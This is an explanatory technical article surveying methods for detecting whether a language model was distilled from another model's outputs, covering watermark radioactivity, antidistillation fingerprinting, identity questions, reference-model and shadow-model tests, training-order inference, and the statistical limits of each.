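Sander and colleagues call text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in a model that trains on it. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained Llama-1-7B students on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs.

An auditor with the suspect model's parameters can test it without having it generate text. The auditor feeds it the teacher's marked text and checks, after each token, whether the token it predicts next is green. This re-creates the contexts in which a student would have learned the bias. With only API access, the auditor has to prompt the suspect and score its answers, counting only tokens whose windows occur in the teacher's marked text. The largest API tests used around 10,000 queries to generate about 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 could be scored.

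The result also depends on whether the provider knows which prompts and answers the student trained on. If it doesn't, the auditor uses newly generated marked text of a similar kind.

| Access to the suspect | Training prompts known? | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API only | Yes | 1% | Below 0.00001 |
| Parameters | No | 5% | Below 0.00001 |
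| Parameters | No | 10% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| API only | No | 10% | About 0.00001 |

*Results from Sander and colleagues (2024). The p-values are averages on a logarithmic scale. For the second row, the paper also gives the stronger figure of 10⁻¹⁰.*

The tests with access to the parameters scored 225,000 predictions. At that sample size, a green share of just 25.6% gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ under the formula above. The strong results therefore come from detecting a very small bias in a very large sample.

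The researchers repeated the tests on different text instead of training many students for each setting, so these p-values measure the evidence against particular students, not how often the test would detect a new one.

A provider's records of its outputs can help even if most of those outputs were never used for training. In a test with 5% marked training data and access to the parameters, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of the recorded outputs had been used for training. When only one in a thousand had been used, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶, little better than with no records. A provider that has identified some of a campaign's accounts could therefore run a much stronger test on the student, even if the copier discarded most of the outputs it collected.

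A copier is unlikely to hand over its model. An auditor would need more than API access to run the copier's own training traces through the suspect model, so *Watermark Basins* describes this test as idealized.

The auditor also has to test the student on text similar to the marked text. For a student trained on marked English text, testing in English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Testing in four other languages gave p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008, probably because those languages share few windows with English.

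### Later tests and other marks

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, replacing a few training batches with marked test questions. For ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, replacing four batches out of 10,000 raised the score by 4.3 points, and the test for the mark gave a p-value of 0.001. With four batches, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ for a larger question set and 0.06 for a smaller one. The auditor knew the marked text and had the model's parameters, which made detection easier, but the results show that a model can also learn a mark during the first stage of training.

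The same experiments show how much the p-value depends on the number of tokens scored. In three models, 53% of the predictions were green, compared with an expected 50%, but the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ for the model with 5,000 scored tokens and about 10⁻³⁹ for the one with 47,000.

*TextSeal* (2026), from Meta, tested three other watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, on reasoning traces for math problems. All three could be detected in students with access to the students' parameters, so math text is unpredictable enough for a watermark to transfer. The students improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on GSM8K, about as much as a student trained on unmarked traces, so the watermarks didn't make the traces worse for training.

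A watermark that is easier to detect in the teacher's text isn't necessarily easier to detect in a student, so a provider that wants to recognize students has to test its watermark on them. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to TextSeal that detects 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers at the same false positive rate. But in the 2024 experiments, green lists based on windows of one, two and four tokens were about equally detectable in the training text, while the students' p-values were about 10⁻⁴⁴, 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.04. Longer windows recur less often, so a student has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

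A student can acquire a mark without ever seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student trained only on the teacher's numerical scores acquired a mark that appeared in both the form of its answers and its problem-solving strategies. If a provider marks its model's scores, a developer at another company who uses the model only as a grader could therefore also leave evidence.

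### Choosing marks that a student will learn

A green-list watermark boosts every green token equally, including tokens that a student would hardly ever write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead boosts the green tokens that should change a student most. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which was designed to make outputs less useful for training, to leave a mark.

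As in the original method, a proxy student stands in for the copier's model. Let q be the proxy's probability for a candidate token, and let L be its total probability for all green tokens. The method adds λΔ to the token's logit, where

Δ = q(1 − L) for a green token and Δ = −qL for any other token.

Suppose the proxy gives "total" a probability of 60%, "sum" 30% and "amount" 10%, and only "total" and "amount" are green. Then L is 0.7, and Δ is 0.18 for "total", −0.21 for "sum" and 0.03 for "amount". An ordinary green list would boost "total" and "amount" equally, but this method boosts "total" six times as much as "amount" because the student is more likely to use it.

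Δ approximates how much training the proxy on a token would raise its probability of writing green tokens in that context. The approximation treats changes to all logits as equally easy to learn, which is exactly true only if training changes just the proxy's last layer.

The method also barely changes the probabilities when the teacher and proxy are both nearly certain of the next token. Suppose both are 99.9% sure of a token that isn't green, and one green token has the remaining 0.1%. An ordinary green list with δ = 6 would raise the green token's probability to about 29%, which could easily put a wrong number into a calculation. The new method with λ = 140 would raise it to about 0.13%. Xu and colleagues used both settings in their main comparison.

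Their test takes the average probability g that the suspect writes a green token after each of n contexts whose windows are all different. With API access only, g is the share of green tokens in single samples. They prove that if the suspect's outputs are independent of the key, then

p = exp[−2n(g − γ)²]

is a valid p-value whenever g exceeds γ. It may overstate the probability of an innocent result but never understates it. This safety costs some tokens. For a green share of 27% against an expected 25%, reaching 0.00001 takes about 14,400 contexts, compared with 8,500 by the binomial calculation.

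### A better mark, but an expensive one

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K at nearly equal teacher accuracy, 67% for theirs and 66% for the green list. For each method, they trained 100 students on marked answers. They also trained 100 students on unmarked answers. In the most realistic setting, the auditor had only API access, didn't have the training text, and had used a proxy from a different model family than the student. The new method detected 55% of the students trained on marked answers without flagging any trained on unmarked answers, and the green list detected 24%.

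That is a clear improvement, but the test is still weak. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same trials. The evidence is much weaker than in the 2024 experiments, which reached p-values of 0.00001. This is probably in part because the students were trained more lightly. They went through fewer than 7,500 problems once, using a method that updates few parameters, and Sander and colleagues had found that a single pass and a similar method both weakened the trace. When the auditor did have the training text but the proxy and student were different models, the new method was no better than a green list.

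The marks also made the teacher much worse at math. It solved about 80% of grade school problems with a weak version of either mark, 66% to 67% in the main comparison, and about 40% with the strongest versions shown. Few customers would accept a teacher that gets a third of these problems wrong, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers sent to suspected copiers. But the provider must first identify those accounts, and the student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In their experiments, both methods gave weaker evidence as the marked share fell, and neither gave strong evidence when that share was very small.

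### When innocent models look marked

The secret key is random, but the provider has to choose one key and keep using it. Fernandez and colleagues explain that a particular key can by chance favor common phrases, so that ordinary text contains 50.5% green tokens instead of 50%. This bias hardly matters in a short text, but over 225,000 tokens it would give a typical model that was not trained on the provider's outputs a p-value of about one in a million.

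They dealt with this by trying 50 keys on unmarked text and keeping the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid test's should be. They then checked the error rates of the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider could also run the finished test on several models that it knows were not trained on its outputs. The provider has to choose the key before marking any outputs, because someone who tries 1,000 keys on a suspected student can expect to find one with a p-value of about 0.001 by chance.

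Some watermarks that work well for detecting AI-written text can produce false accusations when used to test a model, even with a good key. WaterMax generates several unmarked versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This favors contexts where the natural next word happens to be green, so an innocent model will predict too many green tokens just by choosing natural next words. Fernandez and colleagues ran about 100,000 tokens of such text through an innocent model and got a p-value of one in a million, while two versions of the ordinary green list gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.76.

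### How a mark gets lost

Green-list marks depend on exact tokens in a particular order, so paraphrasing can remove them while keeping the content. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which paraphrasing the answers before training removed the mark but not the knowledge. A negative result from a green-list test therefore doesn't rule out distillation. The paper proposes marking how the teacher interacts with users instead of which tokens it picks, and presents this as a viable addition to the other methods.

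Further training weakens a mark more gradually. Sander and colleagues took a student trained on data that was 10% marked and trained it again on human-written text. The average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The exponent grows roughly with the square of the bias, so halving the exponent means the bias fell by only about 30%. About twice as many equally informative tokens would make up for this. *Radioactive Feedback* also reports that its mark remained detectable after continued training, although targeted removal weakened it further.

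A suspect model is also harder to test if it uses a different tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), because the auditor can score only the tokens that both models share.

### What a mark can't show

A mark can't identify students trained on text the teacher generated before the provider introduced the mark. *Radioactive Feedback* cites an August 2026 Anthropic post, *How Claude's text watermark works*. If Anthropic introduced its watermark that month, the watermark can't help trace outputs collected in the campaigns the company reported for May to July.

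The p-value does not indicate how marked text reached the suspect. Customers will publish some of a provider's marked outputs, and other developers may unknowingly train on them. Marked text can also come from people hired to write training examples, if they use a chatbot. Someone who learned to imitate the watermark could plant forged text where a competitor would collect it.

A provider can narrow down the source of marked text by using a different key for each suspected group of accounts, as the 2025 benchmark study used one key per benchmark. Text marked with one group's key is less likely to have come from an unrelated customer. The provider then has to correct the p-value for the number of keys it tests. With 100 keys, a p-value of 0.00001 for the best match becomes about 0.001.

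## Testing an unmarked model for signs of a particular teacher

If the provider never marked its outputs, an auditor has to judge the suspect by its ordinary behavior, without a secret key to show how an innocent model would behave. The most obvious clue, a model giving another model's name as its own, is weak evidence. The strongest published method identified the right teacher for all 26 students in its main tests, using 200 prompts at a time. But it needed the suspect's token probabilities, an earlier version of the suspect, and the teachers' complete outputs. It also assumed that the right teacher was among the candidates, and was much less reliable at deciding whether the suspect had learned from any of them.

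### Models that give the wrong name

Chatbots sometimes identify themselves as a competitor's product, and people often take this as proof of distillation. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They started with 50 questions, such as which company developed the model. Software then rewrote the prompts repeatedly to get past the model's usual answer, and another model judged the replies. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be some other known model in 25% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when they left out cases where the prompt contained identity-related words, so the prompts may have suggested many of the wrong names.

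The result also depends on the last stage of a model's training. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave a wrong identity in 21% of attempts before it was trained to follow instructions, and practically never afterward. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 29% to 8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the earlier versions are more distilled. But each later version is the earlier one with more training, so it shares any training on other models' outputs that the earlier one had. It seems more likely that the extra training taught the model its own name.

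A student model can still name its own developer correctly. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer. A model that was not distilled can also misidentify itself after training on web pages that include conversations in which a chatbot claims to be ChatGPT. Models also invent answers about who developed a model. Llama, Gemini and GPT all did so when the researchers asked about "PersonGPT", a name that models had made up in earlier replies.

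### Shared style and shared mistakes

An auditor could instead compare the suspect's answers with the teacher's. Lee and colleagues had a model rate the similarity of two models' answers from 1 to 5. Distillation raises this score. On one prompt set, a small Qwen model that they trained on their evaluation data scored 3.55 after one pass and 4.22 after three.

However, a high score doesn't identify the teacher. On math problems, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student scored 3.78 against R1, its actual teacher, and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.77 and 3.65, respectively. An auditor who had compared these students only with o1-preview could easily have concluded, wrongly, that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's model.

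In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Similarity scores had an average AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Checking which teacher a student's text was most predictable to didn't work either. For example, the film review summaries written by Gemma's student were much less predictable to Gemma than they should have been.

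Grammar was a better clue. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier on the teachers' use of the 50 most common four-word grammatical patterns, then applied it to the students' text. "The tired nurse slept" and "A small boat sank", for example, share the pattern of article, adjective, noun and verb. The classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that students inherit some of their teacher's sentence structure, but the classifier was wrong too often to justify an accusation. The true teacher was also always among the five candidates, which an auditor can't assume in practice.

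Some models have more obvious habits. Rawat and colleagues found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the Llama-3.3-70B answers they checked, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But a specialized prompt format can change Llama's style considerably, so a student's style may come partly from the instructions the copier used.

Two models that give the same wrong date for a battle may have learned it from the same web page, so even shared mistakes don't prove that one model learned from the other. Models with similar training data can be very alike. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two small Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. Their outputs had a similarity of 0.80 on a published measure, while one of them had a similarity of only 0.77 to a model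 built directly from it. A test based on this measure would have classed the separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

### Comparing the suspect with its earlier version

Resemblance is misleading partly because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat and colleagues remove this effect by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself, the reference model. If the suspect learned from a particular teacher after that version, its predictions should have improved more on that teacher's text than on other models' text.

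The auditor sends 200 public prompts, the probes, to every candidate teacher and saves the answers. The auditor then runs both the suspect and the reference model on each answer and records each model's average loss per token, which is lower for text that is easier to predict. The score is the reference model's loss minus the suspect's. Here is an invented example with two candidates.

| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
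|---|---|---|
| Reference model's average loss | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Suspect's average loss | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A scores highest because the suspect's latest training improved its predictions of A's answers three times as much as its predictions of B's. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers, but those were already easy to predict before that training. In experiments with four candidate teachers, the score identified the teacher of all 19 students, while the suspect's loss alone identified the teacher of only 2.

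Ranking isn't enough for an accusation, because some candidate will rank first even if the suspect learned from none of them. The auditor therefore tests the margin δ, the difference between the two highest average scores, which is 0.20 in the example. It has to exceed a threshold τ, which the auditor sets using models with a known history. The test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s/√N),

where N is the number of probes and s is the standard deviation, from probe to probe, of the difference between the top two candidates' scores. With N = 200, s = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.067, t is 4.7 and the p-value is about two in a million. When the differences don't follow a bell curve, the method uses a rank-based test instead.

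The auditor picked the best of K candidates, so the method multiplies the p-value by K − 1. It reports distillation only if the result is below 0.05 on two different sets of prompts and both sets identify the same teacher. The threshold matters because with 200 probes, even a negligible margin can differ significantly from zero in a model that learned from none of the candidates.

With ten candidate teachers and two sets of 200 prompts, an audit takes 4,000 answers from the teachers and 8,000 runs of the suspect and reference models. The paper says the method needs only black-box access, but those runs must return token probabilities for text the auditor supplies, so the method can't test suspects whose APIs return only text.

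### What the reference test identified

The 19 students in the controlled experiments had each trained on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. For some of them, the true teacher had the highest score on every one of the 200 probes. If the ranking were random, the probability of this would be 0.25²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. But this only rules out a random ranking, and the ranking wouldn't be random even for a model that wasn't distilled from any of the candidates, because its training will have brought it closer to some of them than to others.

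The probes didn't need to match the training prompts. The students had trained on math problems, but the method still identified all 19 teachers when the probes were programming tasks.

Rawat and colleagues then tested seven public models trained on R1's outputs: the six students that DeepSeek made and s1.1-32B. The ten candidate teachers included versions of Claude as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3. R1 ranked first for all seven models. This test was more realistic because the researchers didn't know the exact prompts and filters used to make these students.

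To find out how soon the signal appears, researchers trained one small student model on each of the three teachers and saved a copy after every 16 training examples. After 32 examples, the method identified the right teacher every time. The first 16 examples had no effect because training starts with extremely small adjustments.

Thirty-two examples is far fewer than the 1,000 that s1 used to improve its student, so a copier who collects enough data to be useful could leave plenty of evidence. But those 32 examples were the only difference between the suspect and its reference model. A company's new model has usually had a lot of other training since the previous one, and the experiment doesn't show how many of a teacher's answers an auditor could detect among millions of other examples.

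### Where the reference test fails

The method fails worst when the auditor can't see the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, the method didn't identify the teacher of any of the seven public students, even though those students had learned from full reasoning traces. On one set of prompts, R1 wrote about 5,090 words per response, of which only 284 were the final answer. A student that has learned to reason at length before answering may also assign low probability to an answer that comes right after the question, which would lower R1's score further.

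Commercial providers usually hide these traces, so an outside auditor can't run the full test on the models whose owners most often complain of copying. A provider could run the test itself or give its traces to an auditor. But the provider would still lack its competitors' traces, and comparing its own full traces with their answers alone could bias the ranking.

Unusual instructions also make the teacher harder to identify. When the researchers had Llama answer in a specialized format and trained four students on the results, the method identified the teacher of only two. It succeeded for three when they showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers so that it would write in a similar style.

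The choice of reference model can matter just as much, and can reverse the result even when the suspect and the teacher stay the same. For students built from an instruction-trained Llama model, an earlier model of the same kind worked well as a reference. When the reference was a Llama model without instruction training, the test identified the wrong teacher every time the real one was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters.

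Detection, unlike identification, also requires choosing a threshold. The researchers tested each student on both sets of prompts, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. This gives 76 cases for the 19 controlled students and 28 for the seven public ones. In half the cases, the right answer is that no candidate is the teacher.

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct cases | Students detected | False accusations |
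|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controlled students | The same students | 65 of 76 | — | — |
| All controlled students | Public students | 15 of 28 | — | — |
| Controlled students from other base models | Remaining controlled students | 63 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Controlled students of other teachers | Students of the remaining teacher | 46 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Six public students | The seventh | 26 of 28 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

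*Correct cases only compare the margin with the threshold. The last two columns use the full test, which requires a significant result on both sets of prompts. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.*

In the second row, the auditor calibrates the test in the laboratory and then applies it unchanged to real-world models. The test is right in 15 of 28 cases, about as often as a coin toss. The results in the last row are much better, but all seven public students learned from R1, so the auditor had already seen six other students of the same teacher, and someone investigating a new case will rarely have such examples.

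The threshold transfers poorly because signal strength depends mostly on the teacher. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B write out long reasoning, and the test detected all 12 of their students. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't, and the test detected only one of its seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for the other teachers. When the researchers set the threshold without any students of GPT-OSS-120B, the test wrongly flagged another candidate in four of six cases.

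Even the good results come from tests on few models. With no false positives in 19 cases, the usual 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 15%. For seven cases, also without a false positive, the limit is about 35%. The cases aren't independent either, since the 19 students come from only four base models and three teachers.

Every suspect model in these false-positive tests had been distilled from some teacher, so the figures measure how often the test identifies the wrong teacher. The false-positive rate may differ for models trained without a teacher.

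### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose training is disputed or undisclosed, but they call this a preliminary exploration that cannot support definitive conclusions. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. With QwQ-32B's preview version as the reference, R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. The researchers say QwQ-32B may have learned from R1's outputs. The dates are consistent with this, because the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. R1's parameters and traces were public, so Qwen's developers could have used its outputs without evading anyone's restrictions.

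o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top for DeepSeek-R1. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older, so the comparison also reflects a lot of training other than any distillation.

The researchers had a second clue for o1, which uses an unusual number of special characters, such as typographic bullets. They replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much more this raised the suspect's loss than the reference model's. The difference was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs. It was close to zero or negative for most models not expected to have learned from o1, but one Gemma model reached 0.04.

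R1's difference was 0.94, more than ten times that of the known students. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the difference depends heavily on the reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. A comparison with an old model probably reflects every reason a modern model handles special characters better, including those unrelated to o1.

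GPT-OSS is the least certain case because it has no suitable earlier version to use as the reference. With GPT-2 XL used instead, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. The researchers point out that both may have learned from o1, another OpenAI model and a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. The method can't distinguish a student of R1 from a model that shares an ancestor with R1. The researchers also don't know which model it would identify as the teacher if one wrote the training data and another rewrote it.

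### Training models for comparison

Chen and Du don't need an earlier version of the suspect, because they compare the suspect with the shadow models described above. In their experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and every suspect was a version of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 shadow models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, using a random half of the 500-question audit set for each model.

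For each question, the auditor measures how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning. The 50 distilled models' results form one bell curve and the 50 independent models' results form another. The test calculates how likely the suspect's result is under each curve, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, and adds up these logarithms over all 500 questions.

A single question provides very little evidence. The AUC was 0.67 per question, but 1.00 when the test combined all 500. If the results follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.67 means that the two groups' averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Combining 500 independent questions would increase the gap to about 14 standard deviations. Questions put to one model aren't fully independent, but even the equivalent of 50 independent questions would put the groups more than four standard deviations apart, with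 hardly any overlap.

Asking more questions can't make the p-value arbitrarily small, however, because the test ranks the suspect among the independent shadow models. With 50 of them, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, even if the suspect scores far above them all. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent models, and about as many distilled ones if the groups stay equal in size. That is feasible for a model with 3 billion parameters, but Chen and Du acknowledge that it could be very expensive for a frontier-sized one.

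They also assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the auditor. When suspects learned from paraphrased versions of the teacher's reasoning, their scores fell between those of the two groups. The test still flagged them at the 5% level, with 20 shadow models per group, and the clear separation returned when the distilled shadow models learned from paraphrases too. So the auditor needs a reasonable guess about how the developer would have used the data, and the small study doesn't show how well the test works when that guess is wrong.

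One version of the test checks how often the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Chen and Du call this version black-box, and it also reached an AUC of 1.00. But through an ordinary API, it could take a separate request for every token of the teacher's reasoning, or 100,000 requests for 500 traces of 200 tokens each. The API would also have to let the auditor supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

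### What the copier's query logs add

Chen and Du designed their test for a provider that has identified the copier's queries in its logs and can use them as the audit set. A student is likely to predict an answer better if it trained on that answer, so these prompts should give stronger evidence than public ones. Sander and colleagues found the same advantage in testing for watermarks. Logs can also supply the reasoning that the provider never showed outsiders, which the reference test lacks when it fails. The study didn't compare audits with and without logs, so it is unknown how much they help this test.

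Logs could also make it easier to rule out the innocent explanation that the suspect model merely writes like the teacher. Suppose a provider has 500 logged questions from the suspected accounts and 500 similar ones that nobody sent. If the resemblance is only general, the model should predict the teacher's answers to both sets about equally well. If it does clearly better on the logged questions, a general resemblance can't easily explain the difference. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a similar existing method, dataset inference, which compares a model's performance on training data with its performance on similar data kept private. Chen and Du did not test such a comparison.

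All of this depends on linking the accounts to the right company. If the logged queries came from someone else, the suspect may never have trained on any of the answers. The provider would then be applying a test designed for known training data to ordinary prompts, and a negative result would mean little.

### Testing for a model's weights instead of its outputs

A suspect model may resemble another because its developer started from that model's weights rather than training on its outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test for this that, unlike the others in this section, has a false positive rate that doesn't depend on a sample of innocent models.

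Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model tends to retain data from late in training better than data from early on. A model built from its weights inherits this pattern. Palimpsestic membership inference, named after parchments that keep traces of erased writing under new text, tests for it. The owner of the original model measures how well the suspect model predicts passages from the training data, then checks whether it predicts the later ones better. The random order can't have influenced an independent model, so any correlation between that model's predictions and the order is due to chance. The order serves the same purpose as a watermark's secret key, but the owner doesn't have to change any outputs.

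The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test requires many passages. A correlation of 0.005 over a million passages is five standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Subtracting the predictions of an independent reference model reduces the number of passages needed about tenfold. In tests on more than 40 models built from Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also suggested, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, that a Pythia model researchers often use was trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation.

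If an API returns only text, the owner can run this test by sampling the next word and checking it against the training data. With one sample for each of 3 million passages, the p-value for an OLMo model was 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated in May 2025 that a test using 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at one commercial API's prices.

The test becomes much harder if the owner can't query the suspect and has only text it wrote, such as social media posts. One version counts short passages that the text shares with each part of the training data. Even for an unmodified copy of the original model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million, and 0.0003 with 19.2 million.

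Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to retrain copies of the model on the last part of its training data in a different order. The test then checks whether the original assigns the suspect text a higher probability than the copies do. With two retrained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014 on 640 tokens, but a quarter of the p-values were above 0.06.

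None of these experiments tested students that had learned only from a teacher's outputs. Such a student isn't strictly independent of the teacher's training run, so the test could in principle detect it. But the original model's text carries so little information about the training order that a student would probably inherit even less. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out distillation. A strong positive result mainly suggests that the developer built on the original model's weights, which may be legal if that model was openly released.

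### How the methods compare

| Method | What the auditor needs | Probes or tokens | Measured performance | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity questions, Lee and colleagues | Text from the suspect | 50 initial prompts, rewritten repeatedly | No error rate for detecting distillation | Wrong names come from distillation, not web text or invention |
| Grammar patterns, Wadhwa and colleagues | Text from the suspect and each candidate | Up to 200 test items per model | 51% to 71% accuracy with five candidates | The teacher is a candidate |
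| Identification with a reference model, Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities from the suspect and its earlier version, complete outputs from the candidates | 200 probes | 19 of 19 controlled and 7 of 7 public students, but 0 of 7 with final answers only | One teacher, which is a candidate, and a suitable earlier version |
| Detection with a reference model, Rawat and colleagues | The same, plus students with known teachers to set the threshold | 200 probes from each of two prompt sets | 13 of 19 controlled students detected. False accusations in 0 of 19 cases with familiar teachers and 5 of 19 with an unseen one | The threshold suits the teacher in question |
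| Shadow models, Chen and Du | Token probabilities or next-token choices from the suspect, the teacher's reasoning, 100 shadow models | 500 questions | Every student detected at a significance level of 2% | Questions from the suspect's training data, and the same training procedure |
| Training order, with queries, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities or sampled text from the suspect, the original model's training order | 100,000 to 5 million passages of 64 tokens in the main tests | p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six of more than 40 cases | Shuffled training data, and a suspect built from the original's weights |
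| Training order, from text alone, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Text from the suspect, the original model's training order | Several hundred thousand to millions of tokens, or a few hundred with retrained copies | Median p-value of 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. With retrained copies, 0.0014 with 640 tokens | The same |

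## Judging whether a positive result proves distillation

A very small p-value makes chance an implausible explanation for a positive result. It doesn't show that the suspect's developer queried the teacher, because the teacher's text can reach a student model by other routes. It also doesn't show that the auditor's assumptions about how innocent models behave were correct.

### Other ways to get the same result

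Chatbot answers are now common on the web, so a developer who trains on recent web pages will train on some of the teacher's text without querying the teacher. An outside auditor can run the same test on models that other developers trained on web pages from the same period. If these models score about as high as the suspect, web text is enough to explain the suspect's score. A provider with logs can also make the sharper comparison described earlier, between logged questions and similar ones that nobody sent.

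The text may also come from a dataset that someone else compiled. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a public model that Rawat and colleagues examined, was trained to program on synthetic data written by several reasoning models, including R1. The auditor can check for this by training a small model on the public dataset and seeing whether it gives an equally strong result. Private conversation logs, which Tom's Hardware calls an elusive route, are harder to rule out, because the auditor would need the seller's or buyer's records, or a watermark with a different key for each group of customers.

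Two models, A and B, can also resemble each other because both learned from a third, C. B will then predict A's text more easily even if B's developer never saw any of it. Adding C as a candidate should reveal this, because B should fit C's text at least as well as A's, but the auditor needs C's complete outputs. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, they included o1 as a candidate and it ranked low, but they warn that o1's hidden reasoning makes its score too low. Release dates are easier to check, and they help because a model can't learn from one that doesn't exist yet.

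The test can also miss distillation when the suspect model had several teachers. Suppose teachers A and B score 0.30 and 0.28, and the next candidate scores 0.10. The margin between the top two is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.067, so the test finds no distillation. Removing A from the list and running the test again gives B a margin of 0.18. B might still score well because its outputs resemble A's, so the auditor should also train a student on A alone and check how high B scores for that student.

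In a February 2026 letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese developers had moved to multi-stage pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training. Rawat and colleagues validated their test on one teacher and one final stage of fine-tuning. If OpenAI is right, nobody has measured the test's error rate on the models OpenAI most wants to test.

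Finally, the reference model may be unsuitable, for example because it is much older than the suspect. The auditor can repeat the test with several reference models and see whether the same teacher still ranks first. An even better check is a placebo test, in which the auditor compares a model known not to be distilled with an equally old reference model and sees whether the test flags it too.

### Why more probes don't help

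The average score in such a test is the sum of the effect of distillation, any bias from the causes above, and random noise. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of probes, n, grows. The bias doesn't shrink, because it pushes the probes in the same direction. With enough probes, even a tiny bias will therefore produce a very low p-value.

For example, Rawat and colleagues tested nine comparison models for o1's special characters. They didn't expect any of these models to have learned from o1, but three gave significant results. For the instruction-trained Gemma-3-12B, 100 probes were enough for a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The instruction-trained Gemma-3-27B showed a much smaller difference, with a p-value of 0.027. If the auditor used 1,000 probes and the average difference stayed the same, that p-value would fall below one in a million, but the extra probes would not change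 whether the model had been distilled from o1.

The researchers therefore rely on the size of the difference, which was clearly larger in the models they knew were distilled from o1. This is a more sensible standard, but nine comparison models are too few to show how large the difference can get in models that weren't distilled from o1.

Requiring two sets of prompts to agree doesn't remove a bias if both sets use the same reference model and the same candidates. An auditor needs to know how often the whole procedure flags a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's power divided by its false positive rate. For Rawat and colleagues' test with an unfamiliar teacher, that is 13/19 divided by 5/19, or 2.6, even though many of the p-values were below 10⁻²⁰. This is a rough estimate because there were few cases, but it suggests that a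 positive result is much weaker evidence of distillation than those p-values imply.

### Testing 40 models against ten teachers

Suppose an auditor tests one model from each of 40 developers against ten possible teachers, which makes 400 tests. If none of the models was distilled from any of these teachers and each test has a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor should expect about 20 false accusations. If the tests are independent, about 16 of the 40 developers will face at least one.

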